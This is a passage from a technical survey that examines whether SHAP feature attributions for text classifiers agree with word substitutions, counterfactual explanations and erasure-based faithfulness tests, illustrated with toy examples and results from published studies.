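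They then compared classifiers on sentences from HateCheck. The table shows the results for "Muslims" with two abusive language detectors trained on different datasets. The first three columns of numbers come from explicitly hateful sentences, and the last column shows how often each detector flagged neutral or positive sentences about Muslims.

| Training data | SHAP weight | Necessity | Sufficiency | False alarms |
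|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 22% |

The SHAP weights are nearly equal, but the first detector made more than three times as many false alarms, a difference that sufficiency revealed. The false alarms are useful evidence because they come from other sentences and don't depend on either explanation method. SHAP still had some use for the four other classifiers in the study. "Muslims" had average weights between 0.75 and 0.95 for these classifiers, and all four wrongly flagged at least 78% of the harmless sentences.

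### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem about every attribution method that is complete (another word for efficient) and linear (which includes being additive), such as SHAP and integrated gradients. The problem therefore doesn't depend on cleverly chosen examples or on the details of SHAP.

Suppose a user uses the weights to answer a yes-or-no question about the model's behavior near the input, such as whether increasing a certain feature would increase the output. The theorem shows that, in the worst case over a broad class of models, no rule for reading the weights does better than random guessing. If a rule answers "yes" at least 80% of the time for every model where "yes" is correct, it also answers "yes" about 80% of the time for some models where "no" is correct.

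Suppose a model has a single numerical input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1, and its output equals its input at both points. Completeness then fixes the weight at 1, whatever the model does elsewhere. As the input goes above 1, the output of one such model may rise while that of another may fall. Both models have the same weight, so you can't tell from the weight which way the output will move.

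The proof needs several assumptions:

- The inputs are continuous or can take enough different values.
- The baseline lies outside the region near the input that the question concerns.
- The class of models is rich enough to include functions made of several linear pieces, which neural networks can represent.

The theorem doesn't apply when these assumptions fail. In a linear model, each feature has the same effect everywhere, so its weight shows how the output will respond. Knowing something else about a model's structure can help in a similar way. Gradients can still describe the response to very small changes. The theorem also doesn't rule out running the model repeatedly on the inputs in question, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that this works with enough runs. A substitution test is a simple case of this. Someone who wants to know what happens when "film" becomes "flop" can make the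 change and run the classifier.

The theorem shows that we can't always answer such questions from the weights, but not how often the weights are inadequate in practice. It applies even to SHAP weights that are calculated exactly, so it isn't evidence that any particular weight was miscalculated.

### Are the weights themselves at fault?

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) take a harsher view in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. They call SHAP weights misleading whenever a feature that can help to change the prediction gets a weight of 0, or a feature that cannot gets any other weight. One of their examples has two features, each either 0 or 1:

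| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The input to explain is the first row. The output is 1 as long as feature 1 keeps its value, so only a change to feature 1 can alter the prediction. Létoffé and colleagues calculate the SHAP weights by averaging the output over the possible values of the hidden features. With both features hidden, the average is 0.75, and revealing feature 1 raises it to 1. With feature 2 already visible, the average is 1.25, and revealing feature 1 lowers it to 1. These two effects, 0.25 and −0.25, average to 0, so feature 1 has a weight of 0. Feature 2 has a weight of 0.25.

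Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping the Shapley formula but changing the values it divides among features. A set of features is worth 1 if fixing those features guarantees the original prediction and 0 if it doesn't. Under this method, feature 1 gets the full weight of 1 and feature 2 gets 0. They compared the method's rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and concentrates on the top five features. They conclude there is essentially no correlation between the two, but their average overlap scores range from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for the small iris dataset.

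The example is a strong argument against treating a feature with a weight of 0 as irrelevant. It is weaker evidence that the weight is incorrect, since 0 is the average of 0.25 and −0.25. Low overlap likewise shows that the two methods rank features differently, as expected when one divides the model's output among the features and the other divides credit for guaranteeing the prediction.

### Using counterfactuals as the background

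The two kinds of explanation can be brought closer together by changing what SHAP compares the input with. For data in tables, SHAP usually replaces hidden features with values from a background dataset, such as the training data. Albini, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, use a set of counterfactuals for the input instead. A set S of visible features then has the value

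v(S) = average over counterfactuals x′ of f(features in S from x, all others from x′)

In credit decisions, the weights now compare a rejected applicant with similar people whose applications succeeded, instead of with typical borrowers, who may be very different from the applicant.

With "A great, moving flop" as the only counterfactual, the toy sentence differs from its background in one word. The other words are the same in both texts, so they have weights of 0, and "film" has a weight of 1 − (−2) = 3, which is exactly the substitution effect. With "A long, slow film" as the counterfactual, "great" and "moving" have weights of 1 each, and "film" has a weight of 0. The weight of "film" therefore depends on the background, even when the sentence and classifier are the same.

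Albini and colleagues tested how well SHAP weights helped people reverse a rejection. They simulated users who changed the top-ranked features until the decision flipped, and measured how far these features had to move. Their version of SHAP used counterfactuals as its background, namely the 100 nearest training cases with a different prediction. On three datasets covering home-equity credit, personal loans and wine quality, it led to smaller changes more often than versions with the usual backgrounds did. But it also tailored the direction of change to each case, whereas the other versions used one general direction per feature. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the directions rather than the weights.

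In *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proved that the two approaches can give identical numbers when both are modified. They applied SHAP to the classifier's decision instead of its score and used counterfactuals as the background. They also adjusted Mothilal and colleagues' count of how often each feature changes, so that the features changed in a counterfactual split a total of 1 equally, with each of c features getting 1/c.

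These changes are not enough on their own, because a counterfactual may change more than it needs to. In their example, six features all equal 1, and the decision is "yes" if

x₁ and (x₂ or (x₃ and x₄))

is true. A counterfactual sets the first five features to 0. Counting gives each of them 1/5, although x₅ has no effect on the decision. The SHAP weights are 7/12, 3/12, 1/12, 1/12, 0 and 0, so they separate the features that matter more from those that matter less or not at all.

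The two sets of numbers are equal if every counterfactual is "maximally sparse", which means that restoring any one of its changed features brings back the original decision. This is the same condition as irreducibility in Martens and Provost's explanations. If we start from such a counterfactual and restore its c changed features one at a time, the first always brings back the decision and the others add nothing. Each feature comes first equally often, so its SHAP weight is 1/c, the same as its share in the count.

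The choice of background had a large effect on the rankings in the paper's experiments. With decision-tree models on three datasets, switching the background from ordinary to maximally sparse counterfactuals gave SHAP rankings that had correlations of 0.43 to 0.84 with the old ones. Applying SHAP to the decision instead of the score changed the rankings much less, with correlations of at least 0.89. This second result may not hold for other backgrounds, because every background case in the comparison was already on the other side of the threshold.

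The more recent *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) directly divides the change between an input and a counterfactual among the features. It breaks the path between the two into small steps and treats each step as a player. It uses these steps to determine how features should share the part of the change that comes from their interaction, instead of splitting that part equally.

Even when the equivalence holds, the weights contain less information than the counterfactuals behind them. In the first of Fernández-Loría and colleagues' systems, the only irreducible explanation is A₁ and A₂ together, so each gets 0.5. In the second system, A₁ alone and A₂ alone are both explanations, and averaging over the two also gives each feature 0.5. Someone who sees only these weights still can't tell whether removing one feature would change the decision. The new weights do correct the third system, where each of the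 three features gets 1/3.

A SHAP weight can therefore disagree with a substitution test and still be faithful. The two results contradict each other only if they concern the same replacement, the same contexts and the same output, and the test that replaces "film" with "flop" differs from the weight of "film" in all three. Showing that this weight of 0 is wrong would require masking "film" in the full sentence and in its partly masked versions, and finding that the Shapley average of the resulting changes in the log-odds is not 0.

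## How can substitutions check the SHAP weights for one text?

Testing a SHAP weight exactly means recalculating it from the classifier's scores for every partly masked version of the text. Substitutions provide a check that takes less computation and uses ordinary sentences. Each word's weight is compared with how the classifier's output changes when other words replace it, to find words where the two differ widely. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) automated this comparison in *Polyjuice* and tested how well people who had seen SHAP weights could predict the results of the substitutions.

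### Generating the edits

Wu and colleagues built Polyjuice, one of the sentence rewriters in McAleese and Keane's comparison, by fine-tuning GPT-2 on about 186,000 pairs of similar sentences. Users can choose the kind of change with one of eight control codes, including "negation", "quantifier" (such as "a dog" to "three dogs"), "lexical" (changing one word or noun phrase), "insert" and "delete". They can also mark the places to change with blanks. The codes raised the share of prompts that produced the requested kind of edit from 5% to 47% for negation, but only from 50% to 56% for quantifiers. Crowd workers thought 76% to 86% of the edits, depending on the dataset, were likely to come from a native speaker.

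Polyjuice writes its edits without using the classifier, which only scores them afterwards. Madsen and colleagues therefore question whether Polyjuice's explanations are faithful to the classifier. This matters less for checking SHAP weights, because each score is still an actual output of the classifier. But Polyjuice may never propose the edit that would change the classifier's output most, so finding no surprising edit is weak evidence that the weights are reliable.

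Newer generators flip more decisions than Polyjuice, as *FitCF* (2025) also found. But checking SHAP weights also requires edits that leave the decision unchanged, and a generator that stops at the first flip produces few of them.

### Two questions about depression

Wu and colleagues' main example comes from a classifier that predicts whether two questions are duplicates. The first question was "How can I help a friend experiencing serious depression?" and the second was "How do I help a friend who is in depression?" The classifier predicted with 98.2% confidence that they were duplicates. In the second question, the SHAP weights were high for "in depression" and low for "friend" and "help".

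| Edit to the second question | SHAP weight of the original words | New decision |
|---|---|---|
| friend → woman | low | not duplicates |
| in depression → suicidal | high | duplicates |
| help → find | low | duplicates |

Neither of the first two results proves an error in the weights, though both look like one. Masking "friend" leaves open who needs help, while replacing it with "woman" makes the second question differ from the first. The new word may therefore have caused the flip, as with "flop" in the toy sentence. Replacing "friend" with "someone" would help test this. "Suicidal" is close in meaning to "in depression", so the classifier may treat the two alike, as the toy classifier does with "film" and "movie". An unrelated replacement, such as "abroad", would better test whether the classifier needs the phrase.

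The third result is consistent with the low weight of "help", but the classifier mistakenly still labeled the questions as duplicates, even though finding a friend who is depressed is not the same as helping one.

### Ranking words by surprise

To choose which edits to show, Wu and colleagues calculate a gap between the expected and the observed change for each word. The expected change for word t is its SHAP weight s(t), measured in probability. Suppose that n of the edits change word t. If f is the probability of the original label and e(x′) is the number of original words that edit x′ changes, then

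observed(t) = [ s(t) + Σ |f(x) − f(x′)| / e(x′) ] / (n + 1)

gap(t) = observed(t) − s(t)

Dividing by e(x′) shares the change equally among the edited words. When "suicidal" replaces "in depression", for example, each of the two words gets half of the change. Adding s(t) to the sum has the same effect as adding one more edit that turned out exactly as expected, so a single extreme result counts for less. If m is the average of the shared-out changes, the gap simplifies to

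gap(t) = n / (n + 1) × (m − s(t))

With only one edit, the gap is half the difference between m and the weight. With nine edits, it is 90% of the difference.

The full procedure is:

1. Calculate the SHAP weights for the text.
2. Generate edits and run the classifier on each one.
3. Group the edits by the words they change, and calculate each word's gap.
4. Select the word with the largest positive gap, where changes matter more than the weight suggests, and the word with the largest negative gap, where they matter less.
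5. For each of these words, show the edit that departs most from the summed weights of the words it changes.

In the toy sentence "A great, moving film", the probability of "positive" is 0.73. "Great" has a SHAP weight of 0.23 in probability, and "film" has a weight of 0. Replacing any word with "flop" or "terrible" lowers the probability by 0.61, but replacing "great" with a neutral word does not change it.

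| Word | Replacements | SHAP weight | Observed change | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | flop, movie | 0 | 0.20 | +0.20 |
| great | long, short | 0.23 | 0.08 | −0.15 |
| great | long, terrible | 0.23 | 0.28 | +0.05 |

The two rows for "great" use the same sentence, classifier and SHAP weight, but changing one replacement changes the result from "less important than expected" to "slightly more important than expected". Likewise, the gap for "film" would disappear if the replacements were "movie" and "picture". The gap therefore depends as much on the replacements as on the original word, and it is hard to interpret when neutral replacements are averaged with words like "terrible".

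An automatic generator chooses what kind of word to substitute without the user noticing. Wu and colleagues observed that one such generator, Polyjuice, is slightly more likely to produce negative words than positive ones in some contexts. In a positive review, this preference would increase the measured change in the classifier's output at every position.

Sharing a change equally among the edited words works well for some edits and badly for others. Replacing "great" and "moving" with "long" and "slow" lowers the probability by 0.46. Each word's share is 0.23, which equals its SHAP weight, so both gaps are 0. But if an edit changes "great" to "long" and "film" to "flop", "great" gets half of the change even though "flop" caused all of it.

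The formula can also flag a word as surprising when it isn't, because it compares an absolute change with a signed weight. The toy classifier gives "A great flop" a 0.88 probability of being negative. For that label, "great" has a weight of −0.28. Replacing it with "long" raises the probability to 0.98, which confirms that "great" counted against "negative". Yet the formula adds the sizes of the change and the weight, so the gap is (0.10 + 0.28) / 2 = 0.19, almost as large as the gap for "film" above. If the formula kept the sign of the change, the gap would be 0.09.

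### What people predicted after seeing the weights

Wu and colleagues asked 13 graduate students who had experience with model explanations to study the duplicate-question classifier. In each round, participants saw a pair of questions, the classifier's decision and the SHAP weights. They then wrote up to ten edits of their own, six on average, and saw the classifier's decision on each.

Next, they had to predict the classifier's decisions on six new edits. Four came from Polyjuice, two picked at random and two selected for surprise. Two graduate students wrote the other two by hand, using the classifier and the SHAP weights to make them surprising.

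Participants mispredicted 45% (±6 percentage points) of the edits selected for surprise, which was the highest error rate of the three groups and only slightly better than guessing. The handwritten edits also had a high error rate, but writing them for 20 original examples took 1.5 to 2 hours. An independent rater found them less natural, judging 85% of them likely to come from a native speaker, compared with 95% of the selected Polyjuice edits.

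The 45% error rate comes from edits chosen because their results conflict with the SHAP weights, so anyone who relied on the weights would do badly on them. It therefore doesn't measure how often the weights mislead people. The error rate for random edits, which was lower, is a better guide to ordinary cases. The study does show that participants learned something from the selected edits that they hadn't learned from the weights or from about six experiments of their own.

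The study also can't show whether the weights helped or harmed, because every participant saw them. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a design that could. The model's answer to a changed question is predicted first without an explanation and then with one, and the difference in accuracy is the effect of the explanation.

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) included a group without explanations in a task about how a model's prediction changes when a feature increases. The 20 crowd workers who saw SHAP weights were right 41% of the time on average. Neither they nor the group without explanations did better than guessing. SHAP weights therefore didn't visibly help with this task, although raising a feature's value is not the same as replacing a word.

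In 84% of their edits, Wu and colleagues' participants changed a word whose SHAP weight was in the top 15%. They would probably have changed some of these words without seeing the weights, since words like "depression" are obvious choices, and the study had no comparison group that worked without weights. But someone who tests only the highest-ranked words can't discover a case like "friend" and "woman".

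Testing only one replacement for a word was not enough either. One participant replaced "help" with "play with", which flipped the classifier's decision, and then wrongly predicted that replacing "help" with "find" would also flip it.

### A word-by-word check

A check that avoids these problems could run as follows:

1. Choose one class, and measure both the SHAP weights and the substitution effects in its log-odds, keeping the signs.
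2. Calculate the SHAP weights for whole words, using several random seeds. If a word's weight varies widely between runs, increase the number of samples before going on.
3. Mask each word alone in the full text, using the same mask as in the SHAP calculation.
4. Replace each word with several others, including a few neutral words, a near-synonym and a word with the opposite meaning. Do this for words with low weights too.
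5. If several words have large weights but replacing them one at a time has no effect, replace them together.
6. Report the rank correlation between the weights and the average effects of the neutral replacements, and the share of words for which the two have the same sign. List the replacements that flip the decision separately.

The table shows the check for "A great, moving flop", which has log-odds of −2 in the toy classifier. This classifier ignores masks, so masking a word has the same effect as replacing it with a neutral word.

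| Replacement | SHAP weight (log-odds) | Substitution effect | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → One | 0 | 0 | no |
| great → long | 1 | 0 | no |
| moving → slow | 1 | 0 | no |
| flop → film | −3 | −3 | yes |
| great and moving → long and slow | 1 + 1 | 2 | no |

The rank correlation for the four single words is 0.82. "Flop" is the only word with both a non-zero weight and a non-zero effect, and the two have the same sign. Changing "great" and "moving" together has an effect equal to the sum of their weights, though those weights seem wrong when each word is changed alone. A correlation over four words means little, so for short texts it is better to combine results from many texts.

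Using log-odds instead of probabilities matters most when the classifier is very confident. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) studies language models that answer a fixed set of questions with probabilities instead of text. In one illustration, a medical note contains two signs of an emergency, either of which would be enough to indicate one. Removing one sign lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943, so the sign looks almost irrelevant on the probability scale.

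Delaunay also planted rules under which either of two code words was enough to change the label. Calculations in log-odds recovered the relation between the words in 89% to 100% of cases, compared with 57% to 82% for probabilities. These calculations measured interactions between words, which ordinary SHAP weights don't show separately. The redundancy between "great" and "moving" remains on either scale because it is part of the toy classifier's rule.

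Users of a commercial service also need to check whether the score it returns is the label's probability. Four of the five models in Delaunay's study return a "confidence" that measures how concentrated the probabilities are. For probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, it is 0.632. An edit that only moved probability between the two unlikely labels would change this confidence but not the leading label's probability.

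The request should also contain only one question. When Delaunay asked the smallest model two questions together instead of separately, 8% to 15% of its yes-or-no decisions changed, depending on the dataset. A user who computed the SHAP weight with one kind of request and tested the substitution with the other could mistake such a change for an effect of the word.

The check also has to remove words the same way the SHAP calculation does. If deletion and masking give a word very different weights, a substitution may agree with only one of them. The unit of text also matters, because tokenizers often split blood pressure readings like the "68/40" in Delaunay's medical notes, and replacing one piece produces a different reading instead of removing the information.

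Rank correlation and sign agreement can give quite different results, which is a reason to report both. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP values for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of changing those features directly. The sizes of the SHAP values correlated modestly with the sizes of the effects, at 0.26 with a linear classifier and 0.28 with a small neural network. For direction, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.16, neither statistically significant. SHAP had some success in identifying which features mattered, but not which way they pushed the output. The experiment tested features inside the model, so the same may not hold for words.

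The check also requires control over which words change. When Wang and colleagues tested iFlip on a BERT classifier, they sometimes told the language model which words had the highest SHAP weights and sometimes which had the lowest. The flip rates with OLMo 2 as the editor were as follows.

| Words named in the feedback | Film reviews | News topics | SNLI, first sentence | SNLI, second sentence |
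|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest SHAP weights | 96.8% | 80.2% | 58.7% | 76.0% |
| Lowest SHAP weights | 97.0% | 77.0% | 61.2% | 78.0% |

These results are weaker evidence against the SHAP weights than they would be if the editor had changed only the named words. Wang and colleagues found that language models often ignored the list and rephrased whole sentences. Across the attribution methods they tested, naming the highest-ranked words instead of the lowest-ranked ones raised the flip rate by only about 1% but reduced the amount of editing by 11%. A flip after free rewriting is therefore poor evidence about any one word, and the size of the edit may be more informative.

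### Flips and attributions in conflict reports

In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) used both word substitutions and SHAP weights on short reports of political violence in Nigeria and Cameroon. They tested six language models that sorted each report into one of six categories, such as battles, protests and violence against civilians. Four were general-purpose models, and the researchers had fine-tuned the other two on about 81,000 African conflict events.

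They added or replaced words and counted how often the decision flipped. They also made neutral changes, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday" or "said" to "stated", to see how often almost any small edit would flip the decision. The table combines the results for all six models.

| Edit | Flip rate, Nigeria | Flip rate, Cameroon |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral changes | 4.4% | 12.2% |
| Adding "unprovoked" | 21.1% | 16.7% |
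| Adding "using excessive force" | 19.3% | 14.9% |

The two phrases clearly mattered in Nigeria. In Cameroon, their flip rates were close to the neutral rate, and the differences were not statistically significant. The highest rate in the study, 66.7% for "violating human rights" in Cameroon, came from only six trials, with a confidence interval of 22% to 96%. Without the neutral changes for comparison, the two phrases would have appeared to matter in both countries. A check of SHAP weights could use neutral changes in the same way to establish how large a substitution effect must be before it counts as a conflict with a low weight.

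The general-purpose models also gave reasons for their labels. When an edit flipped the decision, the new reasons mentioned the changed word or phrase in only 8% to 18% of cases, depending on the model.

Muki and Owolabi calculated attribution weights for AfroConfliBERT, one of the two fine-tuned models, on 20 reports that the models classified differently. They used integrated gradients with a baseline of padding tokens, not SHAP. The token with the largest weight was a verb such as "killed" or "ambushed" in 60% of the reports, and a full stop or closing bracket in the other 40%. They interpret the verbs as a sign that the model focuses on what happened, which would explain why descriptions like "unprovoked" rarely changed its classifications. They think the punctuation suggests that the model also relies partly on formatting.

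The flips provide little support for the first conclusion. Replacing verbs never flipped AfroConfliBERT's decision in Cameroon and flipped it in only 5.6% of trials in Nigeria. But some of the replacements were near-synonyms, such as "detained" for "arrested", so a model that relied heavily on verbs could have made the same decisions. Replacing "killed" with an unrelated verb, such as "visited", would be more informative.

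Some evidence counts against the second conclusion, at least for brackets. One kind of edit replaced place names with "Location X", and in the paper's example this also removed a pair of brackets. These edits never flipped AfroConfliBERT's decision in either country and hardly changed its average confidence.

None of the edits was designed to test full stops. The full stops' large weights could come from the padding baseline, like the apparent effect of the comma in Kim and colleagues' film review example. Deleting a full stop or replacing it with a semicolon, and recording the change in the log-odds, would show whether AfroConfliBERT responds to it.

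## Which attribution methods agree best with what the classifier does?

A word-by-word check tests one explanation of one text. Choosing an attribution method requires comparing methods across many texts, and their results can differ a lot. In an example from *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, a BERT classifier labelled a film-review sentence containing the name "eastwood". One gradient method gave the name the highest weight in the sentence, LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a weight in between. A developer who suspected that the classifier had linked the name to one label would learn little from these conflicting weights.

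Researchers have compared attribution methods by erasing or replacing the words with the largest weights, and by planting words that the classifier is certain to use.

### Erasing the words with the largest weights

Many comparisons use two tests from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for each label. Let r be the set of words with the largest weights in text x, and P the probability of the predicted class. Then

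comprehensiveness = P(x) − P(x without r)

sufficiency = P(x) − P(r alone)

If the classifier relies on the words in r, removing them should lower the probability a lot, and keeping only them should hardly lower it. A good method therefore has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. In Mothilal and colleagues' measure of sufficiency, by contrast, higher values mean that a feature does more to preserve the decision.

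For "A great, moving film", the toy classifier gives these results:

| Words in r | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| great | 0 | 0 |
| great, moving | 0.46 | 0 |
| film | 0 | 0.46 |

"Great" passes the sufficiency test but fails the comprehensiveness test, because "moving" remains after "great" is erased. The outcome depends on how many words the tester erases. DeYoung and colleagues either erased the average number of words that people had marked in the dataset, or averaged the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

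Comprehensiveness cannot exceed 0.46 here, whichever words are chosen, because the toy classifier gives even an empty text a probability of 0.27. This limit varies between classifiers, so *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) uses normalised scores that take into account the classifier's output for an input of zeros.

The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) describes two tests based on decision flips instead. The first measures how often removing the top-ranked token flips the decision. The second measures the average share of tokens the tester has to remove, in order of weight, before the decision flips. For the toy sentence, the decision flips only after the tester removes two of the four words, so the second figure is 50%.

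DeYoung and colleagues compared LIME, gradients and attention weights, which a network uses internally to combine information from different words. The table shows their results for film reviews. The last column shows how well each method's ranking matched the passages people marked, with higher values meaning a better match.

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Match with people |
|---|---|---|---|
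| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Random weights | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

LIME had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency on six of the seven datasets. The exception was a set of clinical trial reports, which the classifier handled poorly. On film reviews, LIME matched people's choices least well of the three methods, so ranking them by plausibility would have put LIME last instead of first.

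*FitCF* extended the comparison to SHAP, computing weights for BERT classifiers of news topics and short film reviews. It also added a third test, which deletes each word alone and compares the ranking of words by the effect of deletion with their ranking by weight. Kendall's τ measures the agreement, from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. The table shows results from the runs with the language model Qwen2.5-32B.

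| Test | Gradient | Integrated gradients | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News: comprehensiveness | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| News: sufficiency | 0.12 | 0.03 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| News: τ | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Reviews: comprehensiveness | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Reviews: sufficiency | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Reviews: τ | −0.03 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

LIME and SHAP did clearly better than the gradient methods on comprehensiveness, but their agreement with single-word deletions was still low. This is less surprising for SHAP than for LIME, because SHAP weights average over many contexts.

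A newer kind of erasure test removes words at random, with a probability that depends on their weights. Huang and Chan (2026) show in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that a method can look better at preserving the prediction simply because its higher weights leave more of the text. When the test keeps each word with a probability equal to its weight, a method with an average weight of 0.75 keeps three words in four on average, while one with an average of 0.25 keeps only one. They correct this by raising each method's weights to a power, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of words.

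With this correction, they tested several methods on Llama and Mistral language models. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with attention. It did well on comprehensiveness, but no method was clearly best on sufficiency.

### When the test and the method use the same mask

Erasure tests are partly circular for LIME and SHAP, because both methods derive their weights from texts with missing words and the tests evaluate those weights by removing words. A method that deleted each word in turn and used the effect as that word's weight would by definition get a τ of 1 in *FitCF*'s third test.

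Such a test can still expose estimation errors. For example, SHAP weights computed from too few samples may predict the effects of masking badly. But a good result doesn't show that the effects of masking reflect how the classifier treats ordinary sentences.

Suppose again that the toy classifier subtracts 0.5 from the log-odds for every mask, so that "film" gets a SHAP weight of 0.5. Masking "great" and "moving" now gives a comprehensiveness of 0.61, and masking "film" as well raises it to 0.66. Replacing "film" with "movie" changes nothing, yet the test appears to confirm that "film" matters, because both the test and the SHAP weight wrongly count the mask's effect as the word's. Pham and colleagues objected similarly to the tests of input marginalization, because BERT had supplied the replacement words for both the method and the test.

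*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness with respect to a stated family of changes to the input, such as masking tokens. Weights are faithful only if they predict the effects of those changes within a stated tolerance. For masking, the model must also have seen masked text during training. The same weights could therefore be faithful for masking but not for word substitution.

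### Replacing the words instead

*Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2021) objects to erasure because it makes different texts identical. For example, two sentences might differ only in their last word, "good" in one and "bad" in the other. The classifier calls the first positive and the second negative, and an attribution method picks the last word in both. Erasing that word leaves the same context in both sentences. If the classifier calls that context positive, the decision flips for "bad" but not for "good", so the method seems to fail on the "good" sentence.

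Their alternative is to look for a counterfactual that changes only the words the method picked:

score = flip rate / average distance between the originals and the edited versions

A method scores well if small changes to the words it selects often flip the classifier's decision. If the classifier returns probabilities, the average drop in the original class's probability can replace the flip rate.

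To find out which test is more accurate, Ge and colleagues used logistic regression classifiers, whose important features they could identify directly. They measured what share of these features each explanation method recovered. LIME recovered 65% for the income dataset Adult and 31% for film reviews. Anchor, which looks for a rule that is enough to determine the prediction, recovered 23% and 54%. Deleting one feature at a time recovered 10% and 5%, about the same as random selection.

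They then checked how well each test reproduced the true ranking of six methods, one of which was the logistic regression's own list of features. The table gives Kendall's τ.

| Test | Income | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Sufficiency | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Flips after erasure | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Ge and colleagues' score, with probabilities | 1.00 | 0.87 |

The counterfactual score did best, but a ranking of six methods has only 15 pairs. A τ of 0.87 means one pair is in the wrong order and 0.73 means two are, so the score's advantage over comprehensiveness on film reviews is one pair.

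Logistic regression also suits this score unusually well. For text, Ge and colleagues changed the vectors that represent the chosen words, not the words themselves. In a linear classifier, the smallest change that reaches the threshold depends on the classifier's weights for those vectors, and the true ranking comes from the same weights. Part of the agreement may therefore come from this shared dependence, and it's unclear how much would remain with a neural network.

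Flip rates differed little between the methods. On film reviews, changing randomly chosen words flipped 87% of decisions, compared with 92% for the words Anchor chose. The random choices needed larger changes, with an average distance of 0.157 compared with 0.109, which accounts for most of the difference in scores. In the toy sentence, a method that picked "film" would also flip the decision, by replacing it with "flop".

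### How much does an editor have to change?

In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) had a language model write the replacements, partly to avoid out-of-distribution inputs. The model they studied, Google's Gemma-2b, classifies a text by predicting a label as the next word. The attribution weights explain why it ranked that label above the runner-up.

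The test has three steps:

1. Mask the 10% of tokens with the largest weights.
2. Have a second language model, the editor, fill the gaps so that the text suits the runner-up label.
3. If the prediction doesn't flip, mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

The better the weights, the fewer tokens should have to be masked for the editor to flip the classifier's prediction. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained three editors, GPT-J and two Pythia models, and used 200 texts from each dataset. The table shows the mean percentage of tokens masked, averaged over the three editors. Texts whose prediction never flipped count as 50%.

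| Method | Fine-tuned: short reviews | Fine-tuned: long reviews | Fine-tuned: news | Off-the-shelf: short reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L1) | 33.5 | 30.6 | 44.0 | 41.2 |
| Erasing one token at a time | 35.2 | 33.3 | 42.6 | 41.1 |
| Gradient × input | 41.0 | 36.3 | 43.3 | 43.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.1 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 44.7 |
| KernelSHAP | 45.0 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 43.7 |
| Random | 45.0 | 43.2 | 44.7 | 44.6 |

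Two simple methods, gradient norm and erasure, did best on reviews. Gradient norm weights each token by the size of its gradient, ignoring the direction. Erasure removes one token at a time and weights it by the resulting change in output. For the fine-tuned model, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients were no better than choosing tokens at random.

The striking result for KernelSHAP may be due more to how the Shapley values were estimated than to Shapley values themselves. Yang and colleagues found that KernelSHAP's word rankings with 200 samples were almost unrelated from one run to the next. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also rescaled the SHAP weights for the two labels to the same overall size before subtracting one set from the other, which can change the ranking. For integrated gradients, they used only five steps between the baseline and the text.

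On reviews, the gradient norm, single-token erasure and gradient × input all did worse with the off-the-shelf version of Gemma than with the version the researchers had fine-tuned for these tasks. KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, already close to random selection, changed little. On news topics, no method consistently beat random selection with the off-the-shelf version. With the fine-tuned model, the methods ranked similarly whether the researchers used an editor to replace tokens, masked them or deleted them, but with the off-the-shelf model, only the rankings from the three editors agreed closely.

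Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh warn that an editor may flip the prediction by exploiting a shortcut in the model. The flip then depends on what the editor adds and reveals less about the tokens that the attribution method chose.

### From weights to counterfactual explanations

If the largest weights belong to the words that decide the label, removing words in order of weight should quickly produce a counterfactual explanation. Ramon and colleagues based two methods on this idea, LIME-C and SHAP-C. Each ranks features by weight and removes the top one, then the top two, and so on until the decision flips or 30 features are gone. Ramon and colleagues compared both methods with SEDC, Martens and Provost's best-first search, which they stopped at the first explanation or after 50 rounds.

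Three of their 13 datasets were text: tweets about airlines, tweets sorted by topic, and newsgroup posts. The other ten recorded behaviour, such as the films people had watched or their Facebook Likes. Each dataset had one linear and one nonlinear classifier.

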